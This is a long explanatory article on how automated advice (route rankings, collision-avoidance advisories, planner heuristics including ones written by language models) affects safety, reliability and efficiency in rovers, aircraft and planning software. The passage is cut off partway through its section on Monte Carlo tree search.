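# Automated advice in safety-critical systems: safety, reliability and efficiency

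## What is automated advice, and how do safety, reliability and efficiency differ?

Automated advice is a recommendation that software gives to a decision-maker, which may be a planning program, a controller or a person. For example, a program can rank routes so that a robot's planner considers some before others, and an airborne collision avoidance system can instruct a pilot to climb. Advice differs from control because the recipient can, at least in principle, do something else. For a long time, engineers wrote the rules for these systems by hand. Many newer systems contain models trained on data, and some contain language models.

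Automated advice matters most in safety-critical systems, where a wrong action can kill or injure people or destroy something expensive. Advice there can change how often the system does harm (safety), how often it does its job (reliability) and how many resources it uses to do it (efficiency). Improving one can leave the others unchanged or make them worse, so a claim that advice "works" means little unless it is clear which one it refers to.

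### From adviser to action

A hypothetical rover illustrates the terms. It stands on rough ground, two hundred metres from its destination, with forty possible paths to get there. Some of the paths cross rocks that would tip it over. Checking whether a path is passable requires a slow geometric calculation on a weak onboard computer, so checking all forty would take up much of the driving time.

The *adviser* produces the recommendation, in this case by using the terrain map to rank the forty paths by how likely each is to be passable. The *planner* is software that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the present situation to the goal. It combines the ranking with the length of each path and proposes one. A *safety checker*, separate from both, runs the slow calculation on the proposed path and accepts or rejects it against explicit conditions, such as a maximum tilt and a minimum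 clearance under the chassis. If the checker rejects the path, the planner proposes another. If no path passes, or no advice arrives, the rover switches to a *fallback*, a simpler behaviour that engineers trust to be safe. This rover's fallback is to stand still and wait for instructions. *MLNav* (Daftry, Abcouwer and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar path planner for Mars rovers, which combines a learned ranking with a model-based checker.

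The chain runs adviser → planner or person → safety checker → action, with the fallback standing by. Authority sits unevenly along it.

| Link | Output | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | A ranking of the forty paths | None, as long as it only ranks |
| Planner or person | One proposed path | Chooses what to propose |
| Safety checker | Accept or reject | A veto, but no power to propose |
| Fallback | Stand still | Full control once nothing else has passed |

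As long as the checker is right, a bad ranking therefore does nothing worse than delay this rover. But the checker can be wrong. Safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues in a Communications of the ACM column that unsafe control most commonly comes from a wrong model of the thing under control, as when a driver does not see a pedestrian or flight software registers a stall that is not happening. A checker also works from such a model. If the height map lacks a rock, the adviser may rank a path over that rock high and the checker may approve the path. The checker then adds no protection because it uses the same map as the adviser.

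*Synthesizing least-limiting guidelines for safety of semi-autonomous systems* (Tumova and Dimarogonas, 2015) mathematically models a system in which a person takes the planner's place. The adviser is a function that lists the inputs the human should avoid in each state where the human moves next, and the algorithm keeps these restrictions as light as it can. In one example, a human and a robot assemble products from shared pieces. Engineers can program the robot never to reach for a piece in the human's hand, but they can only advise the human not to reach for a piece the robot is holding. The proof of safety assumes that the person complies. If the person does not, the method supplies a substitute adviser where one exists, but only after the deviation.

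Advice and control can be hard to distinguish in the remote operation of driverless cars. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) quotes the standard SAE J3016, which defines *remote assistance* as a distant human giving "information or advice" to a vehicle whose own system goes on driving. In *remote driving*, the human brakes and steers. Here a human advises a machine, but the test for advice is the same when a machine advises a human. It depends on who performs the action and who could refuse.

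### States, plans and chance

A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, such as the rover's position, heading and battery charge. An *action* changes one state into another. A *goal* is a condition on states, such as "at the destination", and a *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one that meets the goal. *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical planning task in these terms. The task assumes that every action has a known result.

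Wheels can slip, so the same action can lead to different states. The usual way to model this is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. *Monte Carlo Tree Search guided by Symbolic Advice for MDPs* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and Raskin, 2020) defines an MDP by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, the probability P(s,a)(s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward R(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and a terminal reward for the state where the run ends.

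*Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (Chakraborty, Raskin and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which a robot crosses a slippery grid with holes in it. On open ice, the intended direction has weight 10 and each sideways direction has weight 1, so the robot moves as intended with probability 10/12, or about 83%. A fixed plan of five such moves goes as written only about 40% of the time. An MDP therefore requires a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every state the robot might slide into.

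### Hard and soft, hand-written and learned

*Hard advice* forbids options, while *soft advice* only changes in what order or how often the planner tries them. Suppose the rover's adviser marks every path over dark sand as bad. Hard advice removes those paths from the planner's list, and soft advice moves them to the bottom. If the sand turns out to be firm and the only way through crosses it, the rover finds the path late with soft advice and never finds it with hard advice. Hard advice therefore lets the adviser make some of the planner's decisions, and the checker cannot undo a mistaken deletion because it can only reject paths that are proposed to it.

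Hard advice does not always make a system safer. A ban on driving over cliffs protects the rover, but a ban on paths that look unpromising does not, and it may prevent the rover from reaching its goal.

The same information can often be used either to rule out actions or to guide the search among them. The robot planner in *FFRob* (2016) first solves a simplified version of its problem, then uses the result to discard actions that look unhelpful or to try the helpful ones first. Discarding actions makes the search much faster but loses *completeness*, the guarantee of finding a plan whenever one exists. The planner in *The FF Planning System* (2011) addresses this by discarding actions only during a quick first search. If that search fails, it starts a broader one with no actions discarded. Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and Raskin formalize the distinction. Advice that removes actions from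 the search must always leave at least one available, whatever the environment does, and must keep a best action among those that remain. These conditions don't apply to advice that only biases which possible futures the planner samples.

Both hand-written and learned advice can be hard or soft. The planners TLPlan and TALplanner, which Drexler and colleagues discuss, discard every path that violates a hand-written logical formula. Learned advice can be just as strict. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Long-Horizon Task Planning Under Complex Logical Constraints* (2026) reviews models that predict which objects a planner needs to consider, so that the planner leaves out the rest and saves a lot of time. However, these models learn from examples prepared in advance, so their training doesn't include the situations that their own omissions create.

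Learned advice can be open to inspection. Drexler and colleagues used a language model to write explicit search rules, and a separate program then certified that following the rules could not go on forever. Neural networks have no such text to inspect, and Chakraborty's group measured how much worse their advice can be than an exact calculation. In the game Pac-Man, they computed exactly which moves gave the best chance of avoiding the ghosts over a short horizon, then trained a network to approximate the underlying scores much faster. Players survived 300 steps in 70% of games with the exact advice and 58% with the network's. With a network trained on the same number of randomly generated examples, they survived in only 18%, so learned advice can vary widely in quality.

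### Safety, reliability and efficiency

*Safety* is freedom from unacceptable harm. *Reliability* is the probability of doing the required job in the required time under stated conditions. *Efficiency* is how little time, energy, computation or human work a given result takes.

People most often confuse safety with reliability. In Fort Hays State University's *CSCI 441*, a software engineering course, reliability concerns whether a system conforms to its specification, while safety concerns whether it causes damage, even if it conforms. Leveson gives the example of a gun fired in an empty desert and then in a crowded shopping mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places but less safe in the mall. She also describes a chemical plant that makes its product very reliably but pollutes everything around it. The plant meets its mission requirement, to make chemicals, but violates a safety constraint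 on how it may make them.

Her argument implies that an adviser cannot be certified as safe on its own, because software only outputs data. A ranking of paths does no harm until the vehicle moves, and any harm then depends on the checker, the vehicle and the ground. For example, the guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket was safe in that rocket, but its reuse in Ariane 5 led to an explosion.

Numbers make the separation easier to see. The following two systems are invented. Each attempts 1,000 missions.

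| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 700 | 950 |
| Stopped safely | 300 | 48 |
| Damaged the vehicle | 0 | 2 |
| Operating hours in total | 2,000 | 2,400 |
| Hours per completed mission | 2.9 | 2.5 |

A has the better safety record, with no damaged vehicles against B's two. B is more reliable, at 95% against 70%. Efficiency depends on what counts as the result. A takes fewer hours per attempt, but B takes fewer per completed mission, which is probably what the operator cares about. Choosing B means accepting two damaged vehicles for 250 extra completed missions. That may be a good trade for an unmanned rover, but it would probably be unacceptable with passengers on board.

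Even A's safety record is weaker evidence than it looks, because if A's true damage rate were also 2 in 1,000, it would complete 1,000 missions without damage roughly one time in seven. Measuring how often a rare harm occurs takes far more trials than measuring how often a common success does.

A good adviser could in principle give A most of B's gain without the damage. In many of A's 300 stops, a safe path might have existed that the planner ran out of time to find. Better ranking would turn those stops into completed missions, and the same checker would still vet every path. But more completed missions mean more driving, so if the checker occasionally passes an unsafe path, harm becomes more likely.

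An MDP combines all this in its rewards. The robot on the ice earns 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise, so falling into a hole scores the same as wandering about until time runs out. In the Pac-Man version, each step subtracts 1 point and losing subtracts 500, so a death counts the same as 500 steps of delay. Both schemes are reasonable in a game, but with a rover, whoever set the rewards would be deciding how much damage to accept for a faster drive.

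### When stopping is not an option

The relationship between the three properties varies from machine to machine, mainly because some machines can stop and others can't. If the rover's planner takes ten minutes too long, the rover waits and may miss the day's target, which is a failure of reliability. A collision avoidance system that issues an instruction to climb ten seconds too late may have failed at safety, even if the instruction was correct.

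*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) cites the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, who calls a system *fail-safe* if it can detect a failure and quickly reach a safe state, and *fail-operational* if it must maintain a minimal level of service despite the failure. Kopetz adds that the safe state is a property of the controlled object, not of the computer. Switching off the rover's planner is safe because a parked rover is safe, but switching off a flight controller is unsafe because the aircraft is still in the air.

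An aircraft's fallback therefore has to fly the aircraft. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) includes a set of requirements for a system that prevents collisions with the ground. They specify the recovery as a roll to wings level and a pull-up, which the system must start when the manoeuvre's projected path, with a margin, meets the terrain. The fallback determines this deadline, because beyond some point pulling up no longer clears the terrain. The fallback also has to work every time it is needed, so its reliability affects the aircraft's safety.

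Control engineers call this pairing of a complex controller with a simpler, verified one the Simplex architecture. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most work on it concerns the vehicle's immediate safety, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. A command can meet all those safety requirements and still leave the vehicle unable to reach its remaining checkpoints within its budget.

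Many machines fall between the rover and the aeroplane. A car can stop, as the rover does, and SAE J3016 describes its *minimal risk condition* as a "stable, stopped condition", but how safe that is depends on where the car stops. Several of Brettin's co-authors had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. Under their assumptions, that response counted as unsafe. The air taxi in *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) can stop in mid-air and hover when its safety layer overrides the normal controls. If an obstacle stays in its landing path, a human has to step in, perhaps remotely, to land it. Hovering uses energy, so the delay becomes dangerous if help takes too long.

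## Why is planning being automated where mistakes are dangerous?

Engineers automate planning in dangerous settings mainly where people cannot decide well in the time available. A rover driver on Earth learns what happened on Mars many minutes too late, and a pilot may have less than a minute to avoid another aircraft. In other cases there are more possible plans than anyone could compare, or too few trained people to compare them. Some of these systems have been in service for years, while others have only had short trials.

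### Signals that take minutes to arrive

Mars is on average about 225 million kilometres away, so a radio signal takes more than twelve minutes each way. An operator who saw a rover begin to slide would see it too late to intervene. For 28 years, human drivers therefore planned rover routes in advance. *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), a news release from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which manages the Perseverance rover for NASA, describes their routine. They studied the terrain and the rover's status, sketched a route as a chain of *waypoints* (fixed locations where the rover takes up a new set of instructions) and sent it to Mars. They usually placed the waypoints no more than 100 metres apart to keep the rover away from hazards.

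The Perseverance rover can steer itself between waypoints. Its navigation software, AutoNav, evaluated 88% of the 17.7 kilometres that the rover covered in its first Mars year (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023, *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars*). The learned ranking in MLNav is meant to speed up the choice among possible paths.

The delay affects the rover's timetable as well as its route. Until October 2023, operators fixed in advance when Perseverance would wake, heat its motors, drive and sleep. They could not know exactly how long each activity would take, so they left generous margins. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) cites a study of the Curiosity rover in which activities took 28% less time than allotted on average. Most of that spare time and energy went to waste, because the next activity still started at its fixed time.

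On 5 October 2023, software called the Onboard Planner took over scheduling the rover's activities. Operators now send it a list of activities with permitted time windows and limits on resources such as battery charge, and the planner chooses when to do each one. If an activity ends early, the planner can start the next one sooner or let the rover sleep. If an activity runs late, it can delay the others. It uses explicit rules and resource models to search for a schedule, then carries it out without waiting for human approval.

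This planner is in regular use on the Perseverance rover. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports more than 400 plans covering over 700 Martian days by December 2025, with an average of 16 schedule revisions a day. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) reports that the rover's idle time fell significantly. *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover's productivity* (Aerospace America, 2026) reports a gain in science productivity of more than 10%. This record is long enough to take seriously, but most of the published evidence comes from JPL, which built the planner.

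### Waypoints from a language model

Choosing waypoints by hand takes a lot of work by highly trained people. In December 2025, JPL tested whether Claude, a *vision-language model* made by Anthropic, could do part of this work. A vision-language model takes both images and text as input. Engineers gave Claude high-resolution orbital images from the HiRISE camera on the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, along with slope data from digital elevation models. According to Anthropic's own account, *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the engineers also supplied data and experience from years of driving the rover.

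From these, the model identified bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples. It joined ten-metre segments into a path, revised its draft several times and wrote the commands in the rover's specialized programming language.

Engineers then ran the commands through a *digital twin*, a virtual replica of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables. According to JPL, they did this to make sure the commands were compatible with the flight software. Anthropic says the simulation also projected the rover's positions and predicted hazards along the route.

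The engineers also reviewed the route themselves. Images taken from the ground, which the model had not seen, showed the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers split that part of the route into shorter segments. An earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

JPL's release says the team created the route without input from human route planners, and the model used the same imagery those planners rely on. Both claims are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of the corridor. It is fairer to say the model drafted the route and the drivers corrected it.

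Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. The second drive took two and a half hours, and the rover made many of the decisions along the way. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* reconstructs those decisions in an animation. As it drove, the rover built a height map from the data it collected and continually compared several possible paths. An orbital image from NASA shows the planned and actual routes as separate lines. Claude was therefore an adviser in this trial and never controlled the rover.

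The drives showed that a general-purpose model can turn orbital images into a route that needs only small corrections, but they are very weak evidence of how often such a route would be dangerous. If one route in four led to trouble, two drives in a row would still go well 56% of the time. The rover also followed the routes after they had been corrected, and AutoNav could have steered it around an obstacle that a badly placed waypoint led it toward. Neither JPL nor Anthropic reports a comparison with a human-planned route over the same ground.

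The claimed benefit is mostly less work for people. Anthropic, which sells the model, reports that the engineers estimate the method will halve route-planning time. This figure is a forecast rather than a measurement. JPL's release gives no figure, but in it JPL roboticist Vandi Verma describes kilometre-long drives with less work for operators as something the field is moving towards.

### Seconds to avoid a collision

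Two airliners flying head-on at 450 knots each, ten nautical miles apart, would meet in 40 seconds. In that time, each pilot would have to spot the other aircraft and choose a direction without knowing which one the other pilot would choose. Collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986 killed 144 and 82 people. They convinced the US Congress that airliners needed an onboard system to catch the errors of pilots and controllers, according to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012). Regulators worldwide now require that system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), on large passenger and cargo aircraft.

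TCAS II sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose *transponders* reply automatically, and uses the replies to track each aircraft's distance, direction and altitude. It estimates the time to closest approach by dividing the distance by the closing speed, which gave the 40 seconds above. If another aircraft becomes a potential threat, TCAS II first issues a *traffic advisory*. A voice calls "Traffic, Traffic" so that the pilots look for the other aircraft and prepare to manoeuvre. If a manoeuvre becomes necessary, it issues a *resolution advisory*, for example to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute.

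To choose the advisory, the software extends both flight paths in straight lines. It then simulates a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming the pilot responds after five seconds and accelerates at a quarter of *g*. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the lowest vertical speed that gives enough. If the other aircraft also has TCAS II, the two units exchange messages so that their instructions complement each other.

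The FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes safety studies that estimated TCAS would reduce near mid-air collisions to less than a tenth of the number expected without it. They also estimated that TCAS II would itself cause some critical near-collisions.

### Advisories computed in advance

Engineers wrote the TCAS logic by hand over many years. By 2010 it contained rules that nobody could still justify, according to *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010). It also relied on a deterministic model, which predicts a single path for each aircraft, although real pilots may respond early, late or not at all.

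ACAS X, the successor family, instead models collision avoidance as a Markov decision process. A state describes the positions and velocities of the aircraft, and an adequate model may need as many as 10 million states. The actions are the possible advisories, including no advisory. A near mid-air collision carries a large penalty and an advisory carries a small one, with further penalties for reversing an advisory or demanding a faster climb or descent. The best policy has the lowest expected total penalty.

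*Dynamic programming* finds that policy by working backwards from the moment of possible collision. In a toy example with invented numbers, a collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and each step with an advisory carries a penalty of 1. With no advisory, the aircraft keeps its height relative to the intruder with probability 0.8, and drifts one level up or one level down with probability 0.1 each. If it is told to climb, it rises one level with probability 0.8, two levels with probability 0.1 and not at all with probability 0.1.

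If the two aircraft are at the same height one step before they meet, the expected cost is 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 for staying silent and 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 101 for advising a climb. The program stores "climb, 101" for that state and fills in the other heights the same way. It then uses the stored costs to calculate the costs one step earlier. If the aircraft are at the same height with two steps left, the expected cost is 0.8 × 101 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 81 for staying silent and 1 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 101 = 11.9 for advising a climb.

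| Height above the intruder | Two steps before | One step before |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | No advisory, 0.1 | No advisory, 0 |
| One level | Climb, 1.1 | Climb, 1 |
| Same level | Climb, 11.9 | Climb, 101 |

When the aircraft is below the intruder, the same costs apply with "descend" in place of "climb", and when both aircraft are at the same level, climbing and descending are equally good. The top row shows how the method limits unnecessary alerts. When the aircraft is two levels above the intruder, the small risk of drifting into danger has a lower cost than disturbing the pilot, so the method gives no alert.

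The real calculation took about ten minutes on a 2012 desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. Kochenderfer and colleagues note that their model has more possible trajectories than the universe has particles. Dynamic programming accounts for all of them without listing them, because it computes each state's value once and reuses it. In flight, the system only has to estimate the current state once per second, as a probability distribution because the sensors are noisy, and look up the best action.

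MGHPCC's *ACAS X* lists versions for airliners (Xa), large and small uncrewed aircraft (Xu and sXu) and helicopters (Xr). It describes the family as using machine learning, but the table in the 2012 article comes from optimizing against an explicit model and penalties. Researchers have since trained neural networks to approximate the ACAS Xu table.

### More plans than anyone can compare

Even with plenty of time, people can consider only a few plans, and the number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of activities. Perseverance's Onboard Planner executed over 12,000 activities in its first 700 or so Martian days, or about 17 a day. Seventeen activities can be ordered in roughly 356 trillion ways, not counting the choice of start times. Battery limits and dependencies between activities rule out most of these orders, but far too many remain to check by hand.

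The same arithmetic applies to air traffic and power grids. Ten aircraft can land in about 3.6 million different orders, and a grid with 40 lines that operators can switch on or off has about a trillion configurations. Controllers and grid operators use procedures and experience to narrow the choice to a few familiar options. Those options are usually safe, but there may be better ones that nobody has time to look for.

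In air traffic control, learned assistance for this kind of problem is at an earlier stage than TCAS II or the Onboard Planner. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), writes in a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that AI is "already being explored" to assist aircrew and air traffic controllers. It distinguishes between AI that supports a person's decision, AI that decides or acts automatically under human oversight, and advanced automation with little or no human intervention in real time. It expects near-term uses to be incremental. The agency's detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, published in November 2025, were still a proposal.

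### Late answers and missing hazards

An automated planner can also fail to produce a plan quickly enough for an emergency. *Robust AI Planning* (2025) argues that planning tools typically need more memory and processing power as problems grow, so people tend to run them in advance on cloud computers. Because the tools rely on heuristics, they may return no answer. A vehicle with a small onboard computer may then have no new plan when conditions change. The paper proposes building a planner for one specific task directly into hardware.

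Perseverance's engineers accepted worse plans in exchange for speed. The rover's main processor runs at 133 megahertz, and the Onboard Planner shares it with other flight software. Parjan and Gaines explain that the scheduler is therefore *greedy*. It places activities in order of priority, each in a slot that satisfies the constraints, and never goes back to move them. Suppose a two-hour drive has higher priority and can happen at any time between 10:00 and 14:00, while a two-hour observation has to happen between 10:00 and 12:00. If the scheduler puts the drive at 10:00, it has no room for the observation, even though both would fit if the drive started at noon. The rover loses an observation but stays within its limits.

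Even a fast scheduler takes time, so an activity due to start now may be late by the time the new schedule is ready. The Onboard Planner therefore keeps a short *commit window* in which it cannot schedule new activities to start. ACAS X avoids the problem by doing nearly all its planning before takeoff and storing the results in a table. This works only if the situation is simple enough to tabulate, and the table can account only for what its designers put in the model.

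Omissions from a model can be fatal. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, TCAS told one aircraft to climb and another to descend. The first pilot descended, following an air traffic controller's instruction, and the two aircraft collided. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, TCAS could have prevented the collision by detecting that one pilot was not complying and telling the other to climb. Its logic did not allow that reversal. Version 7.1 of TCAS II permits more reversals, but pilots can still receive conflicting instructions because obeying an advisory can make an aircraft depart from its air traffic control clearance, according to FAA slides from 2024.

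Less dramatic assumptions have also turned out to be wrong. Before TCAS II was widely used, an analysis of radar data indicated that in 90% of cases an aircraft would need to move less than 300 feet vertically to resolve an advisory. In service, aircraft often moved much further, which disrupted air traffic controllers' work. The developers changed the algorithms, displays and pilot training in response.

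People also leave things out of their plans. Human drivers planned the Mars rover Spirit's routes, and they still lost it after it got stuck in sand. But a person looking out of a cockpit window may notice a danger that nobody told them to expect, while TCAS II can respond only to aircraft that answer its signals, so it gives no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder.

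## How does advice steer a planner, and which guarantees survive?

A planner that searches systematically can guarantee three things. Every plan it returns is *valid*, meaning that each action is possible when its turn comes and the last one leads to the goal. The plan is *optimal*, meaning that no other plan has a lower cost. The search is *complete*, meaning that it finds a plan whenever one exists. Bad advice can remove one of these guarantees without affecting the others.

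An adviser can rank the planner's options, remove some of them, change how often the planner randomly samples each one, or supply intermediate goals or a draft of the whole plan.

| Advice | Are returned plans valid? | Is the best plan still found? | Is a plan found whenever one exists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering options | Yes | Only if cost estimates are never too high | Yes, if the planner eventually tries everything |
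| Pruning options | Yes | Only if a best plan remains | Only if some plan remains |
| Biasing random sampling | Yes | In the long run, if every option keeps getting samples | In the long run, on the same condition |
| Subgoals or a draft plan | Only if the planner checks the whole plan | Usually not | Only if the planner can ignore the advice |

Validity is the hardest guarantee to lose, because the planner itself checks that each action is possible before adding it to a plan. In MLNav, for example, the learned ranking changes only the order in which the safety checker receives paths. However, all three guarantees hold only for the planner's model of the ground, which may not match the real ground.

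### Ordering the options

The standard algorithm for finding lowest-cost plans is A* (pronounced "A star"), which dates from 1968. For every state it reaches, it adds the cost so far to an estimate of the remaining cost, called the heuristic, which an adviser can supply. A* always continues from the state with the lowest sum and stops when that state is the goal.

Suppose two routes lead to the goal. Route A costs 2 to its halfway point and 2 more from there. Route B costs 1 to its halfway point and 5 more from there.

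| Estimated remaining cost | Sum halfway along A | Sum halfway along B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate: 2 for A, 5 for B | 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 + 5 = 6 | Route A, cost 4 |
| Much too low: 0 for both | 2 + 0 = 2 | 1 + 0 = 1 | Route A, cost 4, after a detour through B |
| Too high for A: 5 for both | 2 + 5 = 7 | 1 + 5 = 6 | Route B, cost 6 |

With estimates of zero, A* first follows route B and finds the goal at a total cost of 6. It doesn't stop, because the sum for route A is only 2. It then follows route A, finds the goal at 4 and returns that plan. The low estimates only add some work. With an estimate of 5 for the rest of route A, A* again reaches the goal through B at 6, but the sum for route A is now 7. A* therefore stops and returns the plan through B, even though route A costs only 4.

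A heuristic is *admissible* if it never overestimates the cost of reaching the goal. That is, h(s) ≤ h\*(s) for every state s, where h(s) is the estimate and h\*(s) is the cost of the lowest-cost plan from s. With an admissible heuristic, A\* returns an optimal plan whenever a plan exists.

If no estimate is too high by more than ε, the plan costs at most ε more than the best one. Until A* stops, its queue always contains a state on the best route with a sum of at most the best cost plus ε, and A* picks that state before any goal with a higher total. In the example, ε is 3, so the plan could have cost up to 7. An estimate of 3 for the rest of route A would have been harmless, since the sum of 5 is still below 6.

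Many planners do not guarantee an optimal plan. *Greedy best-first search*, for example, ignores the cost so far and continues from the state with the lowest estimate. Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026), in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, note that this search is complete with any heuristic, as long as it eventually explores every state it generates. Even the worst possible ranking only delays it, but that delay may leave a rover that has to decide in ten minutes without a plan.

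*Hill climbing* moves only to a next state with a strictly lower estimate and keeps no list of alternatives, so it gets stuck wherever no neighbouring state has a lower estimate. A planner that uses it can therefore be incomplete even when another planner with the same estimates is complete.

Pereira and colleagues tried to produce estimates on which hill climbing never gets stuck. They had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, write the heuristic as a Python program. A checker then searched for a state that hill climbing could reach but not leave. When it found one, the model received that state, with the estimates for all its neighbours, and wrote a new version. Over 30 runs in ten *domains* (families of tasks with the same kinds of objects and actions), the model needed 3.4 attempts on average, whereas an earlier method always generated 25.

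The resulting heuristics also worked on nearly all test tasks, most of which were much larger than the training tasks. This is good evidence but not a guarantee, because the checker covered only the training tasks and passed a heuristic if it found no fault in a task within 30 seconds.

### Removing options

If the adviser deletes route A, the planner returns route B at a cost of 6, which is valid but not the best, because route A costs 4. If a rockfall blocks route B, the planner finds no plan, even though route A is open. If the adviser had instead given route A too high an estimate, the planner would have tried it after route B failed.

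This failure is also hard to notice. Once the planner has tried everything left on its list, it reports that there is no plan, just as it would if the destination were unreachable. An operator who trusts the report may abandon a mission that was possible.

Pruning is harmless when the deleted options could not have led to the goal. In the planning benchmark Spanner, a worker walks along a one-way path to a gate with loose nuts. The worker can pick up spanners on the way, but each spanner tightens only one nut. If the gate has five loose nuts and the worker carries two spanners with only two more ahead, the worker can't finish, so the planner can discard this state and everything that follows from it.

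In A*, an adviser can prune a state by giving it an infinite estimate, since A* discards such states. A learned heuristic that can output infinity can therefore remove the only path to the goal. Capping its output at a large finite number prevents this, because a high finite estimate only moves a state to the back of the queue. The planner FF protects against the same mistake with a second, unpruned search.

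### A language model's heuristic with a proof

Tests cannot show that a heuristic is admissible, because admissibility must hold in every state of every task, including tasks far larger than any tested. *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) therefore had a language model write a proof along with the heuristic.

For each domain, a coding agent running GPT-5.6 Sol received a description of the domain and a set of training tasks. It wrote both the heuristic and the proof in Lean 4, a programming language that is also a proof assistant. Lean's *kernel*, a small program, then checked the proof. A separate program rebuilt the agent's files rather than relying on its report of success, and rejected any that added new axioms or skipped part of the proof. It also required the heuristic to outperform an existing planner on the training tasks, because a heuristic that always returns zero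 is admissible but useless.

The proof has to establish two facts. The estimate is zero in every goal state, and no action lowers it by more than the action's own cost:

h(s) ≤ c(a) + h(s′)

Here action a leads from state s to state s′ and has cost c(a). Along any plan, the estimate must fall from its starting value to zero, and each action can lower it by at most its cost. The plan's total cost is therefore at least the starting estimate, so the heuristic never overestimates.

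In the domain Miconic, a lift carries passengers to their floors, and each action counts as 1. The language model's heuristic counts two actions for each waiting passenger (getting in and getting out) and one for each passenger already in the lift. It adds one for each floor the lift still has to visit. If the lift is on floor 1 and one passenger on floor 2 wants to go to floor 3, the estimate is 2 + 0 + 2 = 4. The shortest plan also has four actions: go to floor 2, let the passenger in, go to floor 3, let the passenger out.

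The agent produced a heuristic with an accepted proof in each of the thirteen domains, taking about 70 minutes and $17.30 per domain on average. LeanPlan then solved new tasks without calling the language model again. The evaluation compared it with Scorpion, a leading optimal planner developed by Jendrik Seipp, who also helped create LeanPlan, and gave each planner five minutes per task.

| Tasks | LeanPlan solved | Scorpion solved |
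|---|---|---|
| Ten competition domains, 900 tasks | 281 | 221 |
| Three new domains, 270 tasks | 67 | 51 |

The tasks in the three new domains were not public before the experiment, so the model can't have memorized their solutions. Much of the gain in the competition domains comes from Spanner, where LeanPlan solved 72 tasks and Scorpion 30. The researchers attribute this to the test for missing spanners, a case of pruning that the proof shows is harmless. Without Spanner, LeanPlan leads 209 to 191, and Scorpion did better in four of the ten domains. LeanPlan's lead was largest on tasks with more objects than any in training, where it solved 53 and Scorpion 13. These figures come from one run of the agent per domain, so they don't show how much the quality of its heuristics varies between runs.

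LeanPlan handles only tasks in which every action has the same cost. It can find the plan with the fewest actions, but it can't account for the fact that a rover uses more energy to cross a metre of sand than a metre of rock. It also can't certify that a task has no solution, because its programs represent infinity by a very large number and the proofs rule out only plans that cost less than this number. When the search finds no plan, LeanPlan therefore reports only that it found none.

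The proofs also depend on assumptions about each task, for example that no block has two others directly on top of it. LeanPlan checks these assumptions first and rejects any task that violates them. It rejected three of the 1,170 test tasks, one of which Scorpion solved. The checks also exposed an error in the competition's training tasks, where a floor tile was marked clear although a robot was standing on it.

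But such checks can catch only tasks that contradict the assumptions. If a terrain map is missing a rock, the task contains no contradiction for the checks to find. As Pereira and colleagues acknowledge, a plan proved optimal can be unsafe in the real system if the model is inaccurate.

*LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (Phung, Drexler and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need a new proof for each heuristic. A language model writes a program that chooses which facts about a task to keep. The planner drops the rest, finds the lowest-cost solution to the simplified task and uses that cost as its estimate for the full task. Every plan for the full task also works in the simplified one, so the estimate can't exceed the lowest cost of solving the full task. When the planner combines several simplified tasks, it divides each action's cost among them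 to avoid counting it twice.

If the model keeps the wrong facts, the estimates are too low to be very useful, but they remain admissible. The method matched or beat the best of five comparison methods in four of seven domains. It can use only estimates that come from simplified tasks, whereas LeanPlan's agent can write any estimate it can prove.

### Choosing by random simulation

A fixed plan is of little use when actions have uncertain results, as on the slippery ice. *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) instead chooses one action at a time. It simulates many futures from the present state, up to a horizon of, say, ten steps, and picks the action with the best average result. After taking that action, it observes the new state and repeats the search.

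The search builds a tree of the futures it has tried. In each round, it follows the tree downwards, choosing an action at each point (*selection*), until it reaches a situation that isn't in the tree yet. It adds this situation and estimates its value by playing on from there at random, often several times (*simulation*). Then it updates the averages of all the actions that led there. Selection usually follows a formula called UCT, which picks the action a with the highest value of

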